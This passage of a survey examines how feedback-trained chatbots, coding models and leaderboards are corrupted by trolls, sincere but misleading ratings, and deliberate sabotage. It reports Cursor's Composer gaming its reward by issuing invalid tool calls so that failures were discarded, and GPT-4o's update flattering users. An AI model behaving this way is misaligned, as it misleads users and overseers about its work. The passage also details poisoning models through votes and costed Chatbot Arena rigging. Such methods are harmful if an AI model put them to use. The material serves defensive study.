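Example-level filtering removes each suspect label, whoever supplied it. The simplest user-level filter removes everything from a contributor with too many suspect labels. A combined filter removes everything from the worst contributors, then suspect labels from everyone else. The table gives the classifier's error rate with each filter, and with perfect removal of the trolls' false labels.

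| Kind of troll | No filter | Suspect labels removed | Whole users removed | Both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Combining the two kinds of filtering worked best against standard trolls. Removing whole users was less effective on its own because it discards the one message in five that a standard troll labels correctly, and with so little data the classifier needs those labels. Against safe and unsafe trolls, neither filter helped much on its own, but the combination halved the error rate.

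The combined filter also discarded many correct labels. With standard trolls, about 80 of the 200 labels are false. Based on the detection rates that Ju and colleagues report, the filter would remove about 66 of these along with 57 correct ones, leaving 77 labels, 14 of them false. The share of false labels would fall from 40% to 18%, but nearly half the correct labels would be lost. A company with millions of messages could tolerate this loss more easily than a researcher with 200, provided the filter did not consistently remove the same kind of honest contributor.

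### Scoring a message by its author's other messages

Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler user-level filter, which gives each message x the score

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(the same user's other messages)

Here f(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the user's other messages. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight f(x) gets relative to g. The system removes messages that score below a threshold.

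Suppose a troll sends five messages and labels only the last one correctly. The table uses invented probabilities and α = 0.5.

| Message | Troll's label | f(x) | Average of the other four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude insult | Safe | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Friendly greeting | Unsafe | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Threat | Safe | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Veiled insult | Safe | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Remark about the weather | Safe | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

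With a threshold of 0.5, a filter using only f(x) would catch the first three messages but accept the veiled insult, because the classifier also rates it as more likely safe than not. The user-level filter removes the insult because the troll's record lowers its score to 0.45, but it keeps the weather remark, which scores just high enough to stay.

Using the record can also preserve an honest user's correct label when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a helper sends the same veiled insult and correctly marks it unsafe. The classifier gives that label a probability of only 0.4, so an example-level filter would discard it. If the helper's other messages average 0.9, the combined score is 0.65 and the label is kept.

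This formula ignores the user's other messages when α = 1 and uses only those messages when α = 0. The paper's text contradicts this by stating that α = 0 turns the method into example-level filtering. The example here follows the formula. The contradiction may come from another version of the method, since Shuster and colleagues describe adding α times the sum of the other messages' scores to the message's own score. In that version, α = 0 would ignore the other messages.

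This filter reduced the error rate with standard trolls to 15%, slightly higher than the combined filter's rate. Unlike the combined filter, it did no harm when there were no trolls.

Ju and colleagues then tried it on 527 human messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations. The users had not labelled these messages, so an existing safety classifier supplied the scores. At several values of α, considering the user's other messages identified bad messages better than judging each one separately. This fits another finding from the same conversations, that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another. The test was small and measured only whether the filter found bad messages. It did not include training a chatbot on the messages that remained.

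### Veiled insults marked as safe

Gaslight trolls defeated every filter, and most filters left the classifier less accurate than no filtering at all.

The trolls' consistency helps to explain the failure. A classifier trained on contributors' labels will get many veiled insults marked safe and none marked unsafe, so it may accept the trolls' labels and reject an honest person's "unsafe" as a mistake. Only 29% of the labels that the example-level filter removed were bad, compared with about half of all the labels, so removing the same number at random would have caught more bad ones.

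The result for removing whole users is harder to explain. That filter removed only trolls' labels and caught 63% of them, yet the error rate still rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the remaining difficulty comes partly from having no correctly labelled examples of trolls' messages. The tuning may also have contributed, because the researchers chose each filter's settings using only 24 further messages, which probably included trolls' labels too.

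This failure matters because ordinary chatbot users do not label their own messages. A chatbot that learns to imitate them treats every message as acceptable, much as if a gaslight troll had marked them all safe. For the real conversations, the researchers used a classifier trained on trusted data, so it did not learn from trolls which messages were suspect. Such a classifier still has to recognise veiled insults, which today's language models would probably do much better than the small one used in 2022.

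### What improved BlenderBot 3x

Meta used the real conversations to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues first trained several reward models on different data and compared their accuracy:

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' thumbs up and thumbs down | 80.7% |
| The same, after user-level filtering | 82.0% |
| Paid reviewers' labels | 88.8% |
| Paid labels and filtered user feedback | 89.2% |

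The filter discarded all the feedback from any user who disagreed with the classifier too often. It removed only about one error in 15, a much smaller improvement than in SafetyMix, as one would expect if most of the feedback was sincere. The filter also had little evidence about each person. In conversations that included feedback, users reacted to about 2.5 replies on average, compared with ten labels per contributor in SafetyMix, although some people may have had several conversations.

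Paid labels were far more useful than user reactions. There were about 94,000 user reactions and 23,000 paid labels. In a preliminary check, a reward model trained on 1,931 paid labels reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for one trained on all the user reactions in the training set. Adding user reactions to about 19,000 paid labels made almost no difference.

The comparison favours the reviewers, however, because it treated their unanimous judgement as the right answer. A user may have disliked a reply because it missed the point of the question, while a reviewer saw nothing wrong with it. The paid labels also covered both sides of the conversation, whereas users rated only the bot's replies. The result shows that paid labels better predict other reviewers' opinions, which may differ from what users want.

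Xu and colleagues next tried several ways of training a smaller, three-billion-parameter BlenderBot on the conversations. They scored each version by the percentage of its new replies that the reward model rated good.

| What the chatbot learned from | Quality score |
|---|---|
| Original training only | 83.3% |
| All human messages | 79.0% |
| All bot messages | 84.2% |
| Bot messages, using users' ratings directly | 85.1% |
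| Bot messages rated by a reward model trained on users' feedback | 89.5% |
| Bot messages rated by a reward model that also learned from paid labels | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% |

Learning from all the human messages made the chatbot worse. This was probably partly because a third of the messages were poor, and partly because people talk to a chatbot differently from how they want it to talk to them.

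Users had rated only about 4% of the bot's replies. A reward model trained on those ratings could rate the other 96%, which improved the score more than using the users' ratings directly. Training the reward model on paid labels too added less than one point.

The researchers trained the chatbot on bad replies as well as good ones, using a technique called Cringe loss. For each word in a bad reply, the technique makes that word less probable relative to another word that the model had rated as likely. In the second round, the improved chatbot wrote new replies, the reward model rated them, and the chatbot learned from those ratings too.

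These scores overstate the improvement because the same reward model that guided most of the training also scored the results. A chatbot can learn to get high scores from a reward model without writing replies that people like better. The researchers also measured how closely the replies matched ones written by experts. That score rose from 16.5 to 17.8 with the best method, but fell to 15.2 when the chatbot learned directly from users' ratings.

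The strongest evidence comes from human ratings of the full-sized model. Reviewers rated 85.3% of the original model's replies good, and that share rose to 88.7% after one round of training, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. In a live trial of 957 conversations, users liked 3.5% of the new model's replies and 2.1% of the old model's. They also disliked slightly fewer of the new model's replies.

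The final model's training included a user-level filter, which dropped supposedly good examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. Along with the published data, Xu and colleagues released a subset that excluded people whose messages had triggered a safety classifier. But they never trained a version of the final model without the user-level filter, so its contribution is unknown. The measured gains came from the reward model's ratings and from repeating the training.

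### Staying safe in hostile conversations

The reviewers' 94.4% comes from 213 conversations that were safe up to the model's reply, so it does not measure how BlenderBot 3x responded to abuse. Xu and colleagues tested that separately with the three-billion-parameter version, and the results were quite different.

In the most hostile conversations, 64% of the original chatbot's replies were safe. After it learned from good and bad replies, that share fell slightly to 60%, even though its general quality had improved. The reward model's ratings depended on many things besides safety, and it may have rated some unsafe replies as good.

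The researchers then taught the chatbot to decline when a conversation became unsafe. With a single stock refusal, it gave safe replies 99% of the time, but its quality score fell to 40% because it also refused harmless requests. Microsoft's Zo had the same problem. The researchers fixed it by varying the refusals so that they mentioned the topic, and by training the chatbot not to use them in safe conversations. This version was safe more than 99% of the time and regained its earlier quality score of 90.4%.

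A classifier trained on the same deployment data judged these replies, so the safety figures may be somewhat too high. Still, the difference between 60% and 99% is too large to dismiss. It came from teaching the chatbot how to respond to trolls, which filtering their messages out of the training data could not have done.

The hostile conversations were also worth keeping, because they provided examples for training that classifier to recognise later trolls. The original safety classifier scored 51 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well it found unsafe messages in the deployment data, and a new one trained on labelled examples from the deployment scored 98. Part of that difference arose because the original had been running during the deployment, so the unsafe replies in the data were ones it had missed.

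All these results come from English conversations with adults in the United States who agreed to share their data. Ju and colleagues warn that other places may have different kinds of trolls, and that different filters may work best against them. They also did not study repeated cycles of release and retraining, in which errors that get past the filter could accumulate or correct themselves.

### Newer tests of judging users

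Later work at Meta on learning from users, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About a quarter of the users' messages asked for an improvement to the previous answer. The researchers had a model rewrite its answer in response to these requests, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original.

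Without filtering, this improved the model by only 2.5 points on a test of how well it served individual users, and by 3.3 points on standard tests. With filtering, the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. The filter used reward models to judge each example separately and discard poor ones, including rewrites that were worse than the original answer. The system built a profile of each user to learn what they liked, but it didn't estimate whether they were trustworthy.

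Jin and colleagues also found that training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. This suggests another drawback of removing all of a user's data. If a filter leaves only the most predictable users, the model may train on too narrow a range of requests. But these experiments did not include planted trolls, so they provide better evidence about filtering noisy feedback than about stopping sabotage.

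*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested user-level detection against people who intend to cheat. It examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical test on a person's whole voting record can identify a cheat who always votes for one company's model and votes at random when that model is absent. Normal voters prefer the stronger models, so a run of random votes soon looks unusual.

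The cheat can avoid this by using the public ranking to vote as an ordinary visitor would whenever the favoured model is absent. The researchers could still detect the cheat by publishing a slightly altered ranking and looking for voters who followed the alterations, but this made the ranking less accurate for everyone else. They concluded that detecting suspicious users can make cheating more expensive but can't prevent it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) similarly found that judging voters and judging individual votes both reduced manipulation, but neither was sufficient.

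SafetyMix did not test trolls who adapt. Its artificial trolls followed fixed rules and did not try to build up a good record. A real saboteur could label ordinary messages correctly for weeks and lie only about the few that mattered.

A developer who filters by user is also deciding whose opinions count, which can change the results even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent ratings did not cancel out because they leaned in one direction. Removing these raters may give a better measure of what people really think, or it may exclude people who found the questions difficult.

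A less drastic approach is to keep everyone's ratings but give some of them less weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and lets less reliable raters change the model less. This made models more robust to inconsistent feedback. However, only one of the two datasets recorded who gave each rating. For the other, the researchers used each rating's position in the list as a rough substitute for the rater's identity, and they warn that this may have made the reliability estimates less accurate. Raters are also hard to identify when chatbot users can chat without an account or open a new one whenever they like.

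## Chat assistants and coding tools trained on users' reactions

Most people who tried BlenderBot 3 never pressed its feedback buttons. Programmers who use an AI coding tool give feedback as they work, by keeping some of its suggestions and ignoring the rest. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described how it trained two models on such reactions and released new versions several times a day.

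### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and in September 2025 it ran over 400 million times a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company turned programmers' responses to the suggestions into a reward.

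In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

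Cursor trained the model with a policy gradient method, which varies the model's actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. This method requires users' reactions to the version being trained, so after each update Cursor had to release the new version and collect new reactions. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

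A prankster could try to corrupt this training by accepting bad suggestions. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain suggestion 20% of the time, so the model should not show it. If more than one user in 16 always accepts it, the overall rate passes 25%, the point at which showing it becomes worthwhile. For common code, one person is unlikely to supply that many acceptances. Cursor Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, and 10,000 from one person would be 0.03% of them. For a rarely used programming library, a few people might be enough, as with the fruit bowl in *The Restaurant Game*.

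Honest reactions can mislead too, since acceptance is only a rough sign of approval. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user only stopped to answer the phone. People also accept code and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports how many characters Copilot users both accepted and kept, which is harder to inflate just by accepting suggestions.

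GitHub also releases models more cautiously. It trains dozens of candidates a month and tests them offline. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft then use them in their own work, and only the most promising go to a small share of customers.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described its training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, which took about five hours, Cursor collected billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from people's use of the current version. It converted users' reactions into rewards, used them to adjust the model, then tested the new version and released it if it was not noticeably worse.

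Cursor tests each version before release, so what it calls real-time learning is closer to very fast batch retraining. The tests would probably catch a general loss of coding ability, but they would be less likely to catch a bad habit that appeared only in unusual code.

In Cursor's comparison on live users, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

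The training also rewarded some unwanted behaviour. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a correctly formatted instruction, known as a tool call. Cursor at first discarded examples in which this call was invalid, so an invalid call brought no reward or penalty. If a task had a 20% chance of success, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting it would bring an average reward of −0.6, which is worse than nothing. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

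Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. A question is often the right response to a vague request, but the reward did not limit how often Composer asked. Cursor noticed that the share of responses containing edits was falling and changed the reward.

The broken calls illustrate a general risk of filtering training data. Developers usually discard suspicious examples to protect a model from bad data, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3. But if the model's own behaviour determines which examples they discard, it can learn to behave in ways that get its failures discarded.

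Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to detect, because people trying to finish their work soon notice them, while a model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score. The group adds that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition is hard to meet, because users may reward something in the moment that doesn't serve them. Neither of Cursor's accounts discusses users who might deliberately give false reactions.

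### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

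OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains the model on several reward signals, which measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. It published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data, so the size of the thumbs data's effect is unknown.

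A small calculation shows how an extra signal can tip the balance. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal 1 − w, flattery wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

Training favours the flattering answer over the frank one once the weight w exceeds about 0.29. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.35 therefore changes which answer training favours, even though the users' opinions have not changed.

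None of this required malicious users. People used the thumbs-up button as intended, to mark answers they liked. Filters against trolls would probably not have helped, because they look for contributors who disagree with everyone else or with a trained classifier. If most people prefer agreeable answers, someone who marks down flattery looks unreliable.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a related reason. The company had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it mostly measured the kind of approval that the training had just increased. The new version also did well on prepared questions, but none of the tests of this kind that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users.

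Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases and to block a release over problems of personality, reliability or deception, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release. It still described the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

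### Polite users and other misleading reactions

Few people press rating buttons, so several research projects in 2026 tried to learn from what users type next. *WildReward* (2026) sorts reactions in real chats into five levels of satisfaction. It counts a relevant follow-up question as mild approval and drops reactions with no clear meaning, leaving about 186,000 examples. It also treats complaints about refusals as unreliable, because people often react angrily when a model is right to refuse. This rule addresses sincere feedback that would train the model to behave wrongly, but someone has to decide which refusals were right.

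The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) barely changes the model when a user's next message is unrelated to the model's answer, such as when someone asks for an email to a colleague and then asks what 27 × 4 is. This removes a lot of noise, but a false complaint about the email would be relevant and could still change the model.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) provides the clearest test of screening. Small language models each attempted 30 tasks a day, such as finding a product in a simulated shop, and a simulated user reacted. At night, each model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The 127 trials used different judges and lasted from two weeks to a year.

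One judge was a separate model that saw the user's request and reaction but never the result. Its first version, trained on *WildReward*'s labels, treated a user's "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. Kongsilp trained the second version on more examples of polite disappointment, but three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after learning on the first night from polite reactions to failure.

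When most attempts fail, even a judge with a low error rate can let through enough failures to make up much of the training data. The second version misread 2.9% of negative reactions as positive in a general test. That rose to 8.1% for booking and ordering when Kongsilp left such tasks out of its training, and it judged only about 30% of all reactions. Suppose a model succeeds at six of its 30 daily tasks. A judge that accepts 8% of the 24 failures and 30% of the six successes passes about two of each, so about half of that night's training examples are failures.

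The third version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five models trained with this judge stayed close to the performance of models trained on the true outcomes. They then declined because they had too few lessons, though the lessons were still accurate, and by day 60 they were no better than models that had judged their own work.

Across 97 of the two-week trials, a larger share of failures among the lessons strongly predicted a worse final model. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a worse result.

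Even a system that reads users' reactions perfectly learns the wrong things if the users are mistaken. In a simulated customer service test, customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position.

None of these simulated users was hostile. Asking users for a clear verdict would do little to stop a prankster, who can give a bad answer clear praise.

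How far the effects of such praise spread depends on whether people share a model. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses corrections, repeated requests and explicit feedback to train personal agents, which act on their users' behalf. If each agent learns only from its owner, a prankster can spoil only their own agent. This is a stricter form of the separation that Cobot used. ChatGPT's users share a model, so one user's rating could affect what everyone else sees.

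### Planting falsehoods with votes

Hillel and colleagues measured how much one hostile user could change a shared model by rating its false answers highly. The main experiments used Zephyr, an open seven-billion-parameter model, and checks on a Qwen model of similar size supported the results.

In a typical experiment, the model trained on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The training method, KTO, makes liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable than they were in the starting model. It uses the votes directly, without a separate reward model.

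One goal was to get the model to say that an invented animal existed. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement on 5% of two-option questions about the animal. Afterwards it did so on 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had phrased the requests. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

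Honest votes did little to reduce the effect of the false ones. With only 100 votes for the false news and 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the falsehood 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the false votes all push in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other topics and so do not contradict them.

The votes had much less effect when the model had to answer in its own words than when it picked from a list. For the invented animal and the false news, it went back to its original answers even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary trial with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers.

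Insecure code was the exception. After 200 votes for code that skipped a standard security check, the model left out the check in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues think that strengthening something a model already tends to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. A missing check may also be harder for a programmer to notice than an imaginary animal is for a reader.

The effect also depended on the training method. The paper reports that DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, produced an effect of 11% on two-option questions and false content in 5% of free answers. It describes these results as comparable to KTO's, but the figures are far lower.

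The experiments do not show what would happen to a commercial assistant. Companies may screen votes in ways that outsiders cannot see, and their models are much larger than the ones tested. According to OpenAI, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of several reward signals, so an attacker's falsehood would also have had to overcome a signal for correctness. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a combination. They warned the main providers about the weakness.

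There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone corrupting a deployed assistant through its ratings. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes such an attack as possible but gives no example. *Optimus* (2025) proposes a defence for chatbots that learn from recent conversations, and it likewise treats attackers posing as normal users as a possible threat. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because companies seldom publish their feedback data and a planted falsehood would look much like an ordinary mistake.

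*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for ratings that arrive unusually fast or at fixed intervals, and for sudden shifts, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region. These checks would catch a careless script, but probably not one person who cast 200 votes by hand over a month, about seven a day.

### Rigging Chatbot Arena

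Votes on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, change a ranking of models, not the models themselves. But a high rank is valuable publicity, and because the votes are public, researchers have estimated how many false votes a model would need to reach one.

A cheat must first work out which of the anonymous answers comes from the favoured model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* showed that a simple program could identify most models with over 95% accuracy from the words in their answers.

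The researchers then added false votes to a copy of the site's records, which held about 1.7 million real ones. Raising a model in the top five by one place took between 322 and 1,236 false votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Because the site chooses models at random, the cheat had to start about 206,000 conversations to get the favoured model often enough.

Without any defences, the whole attack would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the program that recognised the model. The researchers therefore judged defences by how much they added to the bill:

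cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + cost of the recognition program

Requiring people to log in makes each account more expensive, and limiting each account's activity means a cheater needs more accounts. A CAPTCHA makes each action more expensive. Rejecting previously used prompts could cost the cheater even more, because they would have to retrain the program for each new prompt. At about $2.20 each time, that would be roughly $450,000 for 206,000 conversations.

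A company promoting its own model could avoid much of this cost by keeping a record of everything the model writes or adding a hidden watermark. Either would let it recognise the model's answers without training anything. The defence therefore works least well against these companies, which have the strongest motive to cheat.

When the study appeared in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on activity, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. It said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

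A cheat does not have to wait for the favoured model to appear. The site gives each model a rating, and the ratings are meant to predict who wins. If models A and B have ratings a and b, the predicted chance that A beats B is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Chatbot Arena calculates all the models' ratings together from all the votes. If model A is just behind model B, a false vote for model C over B lowers B's rating and may let A overtake it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* found that a cheat who used every comparison this way could raise a model about ten places with 20,000 votes. A cheat who used only comparisons that included the favoured model could raise it about four places. Smaller improvements needed only hundreds of votes.

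The same study tried three defences. One suspended people who gave the same response 100 times in a row, which removed 80% of the gain from a cheat who always abstained when the favoured model was absent. Another compared each person's record with normal voting. It caught cleverer cheats at first, but a cheat who cast about a fifth of their votes normally cut the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain.

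The third defence discarded votes for a model that would probably lose, judging by past results. At the strictest setting, which removed any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, cheats still gained six or seven places. This filter also distorts honest voting. If people prefer one model to another 75% of the time, it discards the other 25% of votes, even though they are sincere.

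In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues simulated false voting on a set of about 100,000 votes. Up to 10,000 false votes could raise a model by as many as 20 places, and fewer than 2,000 could raise it by two or three. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so a gain of two or three places on the site's main text ranking, which has over five million votes, might take around 100,000 false votes.

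A large crowd thus seems to protect a ranking better than it protected the model Hillel and colleagues attacked. Honest voters on Chatbot Arena keep comparing the same few hundred models, so their votes directly counter the false ones, but few chatbot users will ever rate an answer about a particular planted falsehood.

Cheats can also change the ranking by asking questions that suit the model they favour and then voting sincerely for the better answer. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, adding comparisons in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Checks for dishonest votes would not detect this method.

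A model developer can also gain on a rival by submitting copies of a model that usually loses to its own model but beats the rival's. This raised models by up to 15 places, and by up to 45 when the researchers combined it with favourable prompts. When wins by weak models counted for less, the largest gain from copies alone fell to eight places, though the average gain rose slightly. Fleisig and colleagues tried none of this on the live site.

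One proposed remedy for slanted prompts is to group similar ones and give each group equal weight, so that cheats could not make Hungarian count for more by submitting many Hungarian questions. But if few people normally ask questions in Hungarian, each vote in that group would carry far more weight than one in English, and a few false votes there could do more harm than before.

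## How far contributor ratings and test questions protect against organised sabotage

Some of the defences tested on Chatbot Arena votes judged people by their records, as did some of the filters for BlenderBot 3 and Wikidata. An operator can rate contributors by how much they agree with one another or by how they answer test questions. Researchers who study crowdsourcing, in which many people online each do a small part of a job, have proved when such ratings work and also tried to defeat them. Both kinds of rating are good at exposing people who answer carelessly or lie about everything, but much weaker against people who lie occasionally.

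### Estimating answers and reliability together

An operator usually knows neither the right answers nor how reliable each contributor is. With the right answers, the operator could easily measure reliability, and knowing everyone's reliability would make it possible to weight their votes to find the right answers. In 1979 Dawid and Skene found a way to estimate both when they wanted to classify patients from the differing opinions of several clinicians.

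*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) describes a version that starts from the majority's answers and uses them to estimate how often each contributor makes each kind of error. It then uses these error rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

In the simplest case, yes and no are equally common and a contributor is right with probability p on both. That person's vote then has the weight

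ln(p / (1 − p))

A contributor's answer has a weight of 1.4 if they are right 80% of the time and zero if they are right half the time. The weight is negative for someone who is right less than half the time, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

Suppose three honest contributors are each right 80% of the time, independently, and a fourth is always wrong. All four answer a large number of yes/no questions. The first round uses a plain majority vote and breaks ties with a coin toss. Each later round weights the votes using the previous round's estimates.

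| Round | Accepted answers that are right | Estimated accuracy of each honest contributor | Estimated accuracy of the liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% | 30% |
| 2 | 90% | 84% | 10% |
| 3 | 99% | 81% | 1% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

In the first round, the liar agrees with the accepted answers only 30% of the time, so the liar's vote gets a small negative weight. This is enough to settle the two-against-two ties correctly, which improves the answers and makes the liar easier to recognise. By the fourth round, the system effectively reverses the liar's answers. Banning the liar would have left three honest people, whose majority is right only 90% of the time.

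If three of the four had been liars, the method would have started from their answers and labelled the honest person a liar. More rounds would not have helped, because the data would fit one liar or three equally well.

### Why a coin toss is less useful than a lie

Raykar and Yu use the word "spammer" for someone whose answers don't depend on the question. Let a be the share of true "yes" items that a contributor marks "yes", and b the share of true "no" items that the contributor marks "no". The spammer score is

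S = (a + b − 1)²

Despite its name, a low score indicates a spammer.

| Contributor | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always answers "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a contributor marks 70% of offensive messages and 70% of harmless ones as offensive, their label doesn't change the chance that a message is offensive. But a message marked offensive by someone who is always wrong must be harmless.

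The score can differ sharply from accuracy. If 95% of messages are harmless, a person who marks them all harmless is right 95% of the time but scores zero.

Because the score is squared, a perfect liar gets the same score as a perfect expert. The score therefore measures how informative someone's answers are, but not whether they are honest. To tell a liar from an expert, the system has to determine whether a + b is above or below 1, and its estimates of a and b depend on the answers it has already accepted.

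### People who lie only now and then

In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) proved how many answers a system needs if it assigns questions to contributors at random. They measured a crowd's quality, q, as the average of (2p − 1)² over all contributors, where p is a contributor's chance of answering correctly. This equals the average spammer score when each person is equally accurate on both kinds of item. For a given error rate, the number of answers needed per question is proportional to 1/q. If half the crowd are always right and half toss coins, q is 0.5. If only a tenth are always right and the rest toss coins, q is 0.1 and each question needs about five times as many answers.

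Someone who always lies raises q, the measure of the crowd's quality, as much as an expert does. The guarantee therefore covers even a crowd in which 60% always tell the truth and 40% always lie. But it assumes that contributors are right more than half the time on average, that their errors are independent, and that each person's reliability is the same on every question. A saboteur can easily violate the last assumption by lying only about questions they choose.

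In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) added simulated saboteurs to two real datasets to compare eight ways of combining contributors' answers. One had three answers to each question about whether two products were the same, and the other had 20 answers to each question about whether a tweet was positive. When the saboteurs lied about everything, Dawid and Skene's method resisted them well until saboteurs made up 40% to 50% of contributors, and then its accuracy collapsed.

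The saboteurs then lied about only 20% of the product questions, or 10% of the tweets, and answered the rest truthfully. Dawid and Skene's method was now among the least accurate on the targeted questions. Overall accuracy rose as more saboteurs joined, because most of their answers were correct, so an operator watching only that figure would not have noticed the sabotage.

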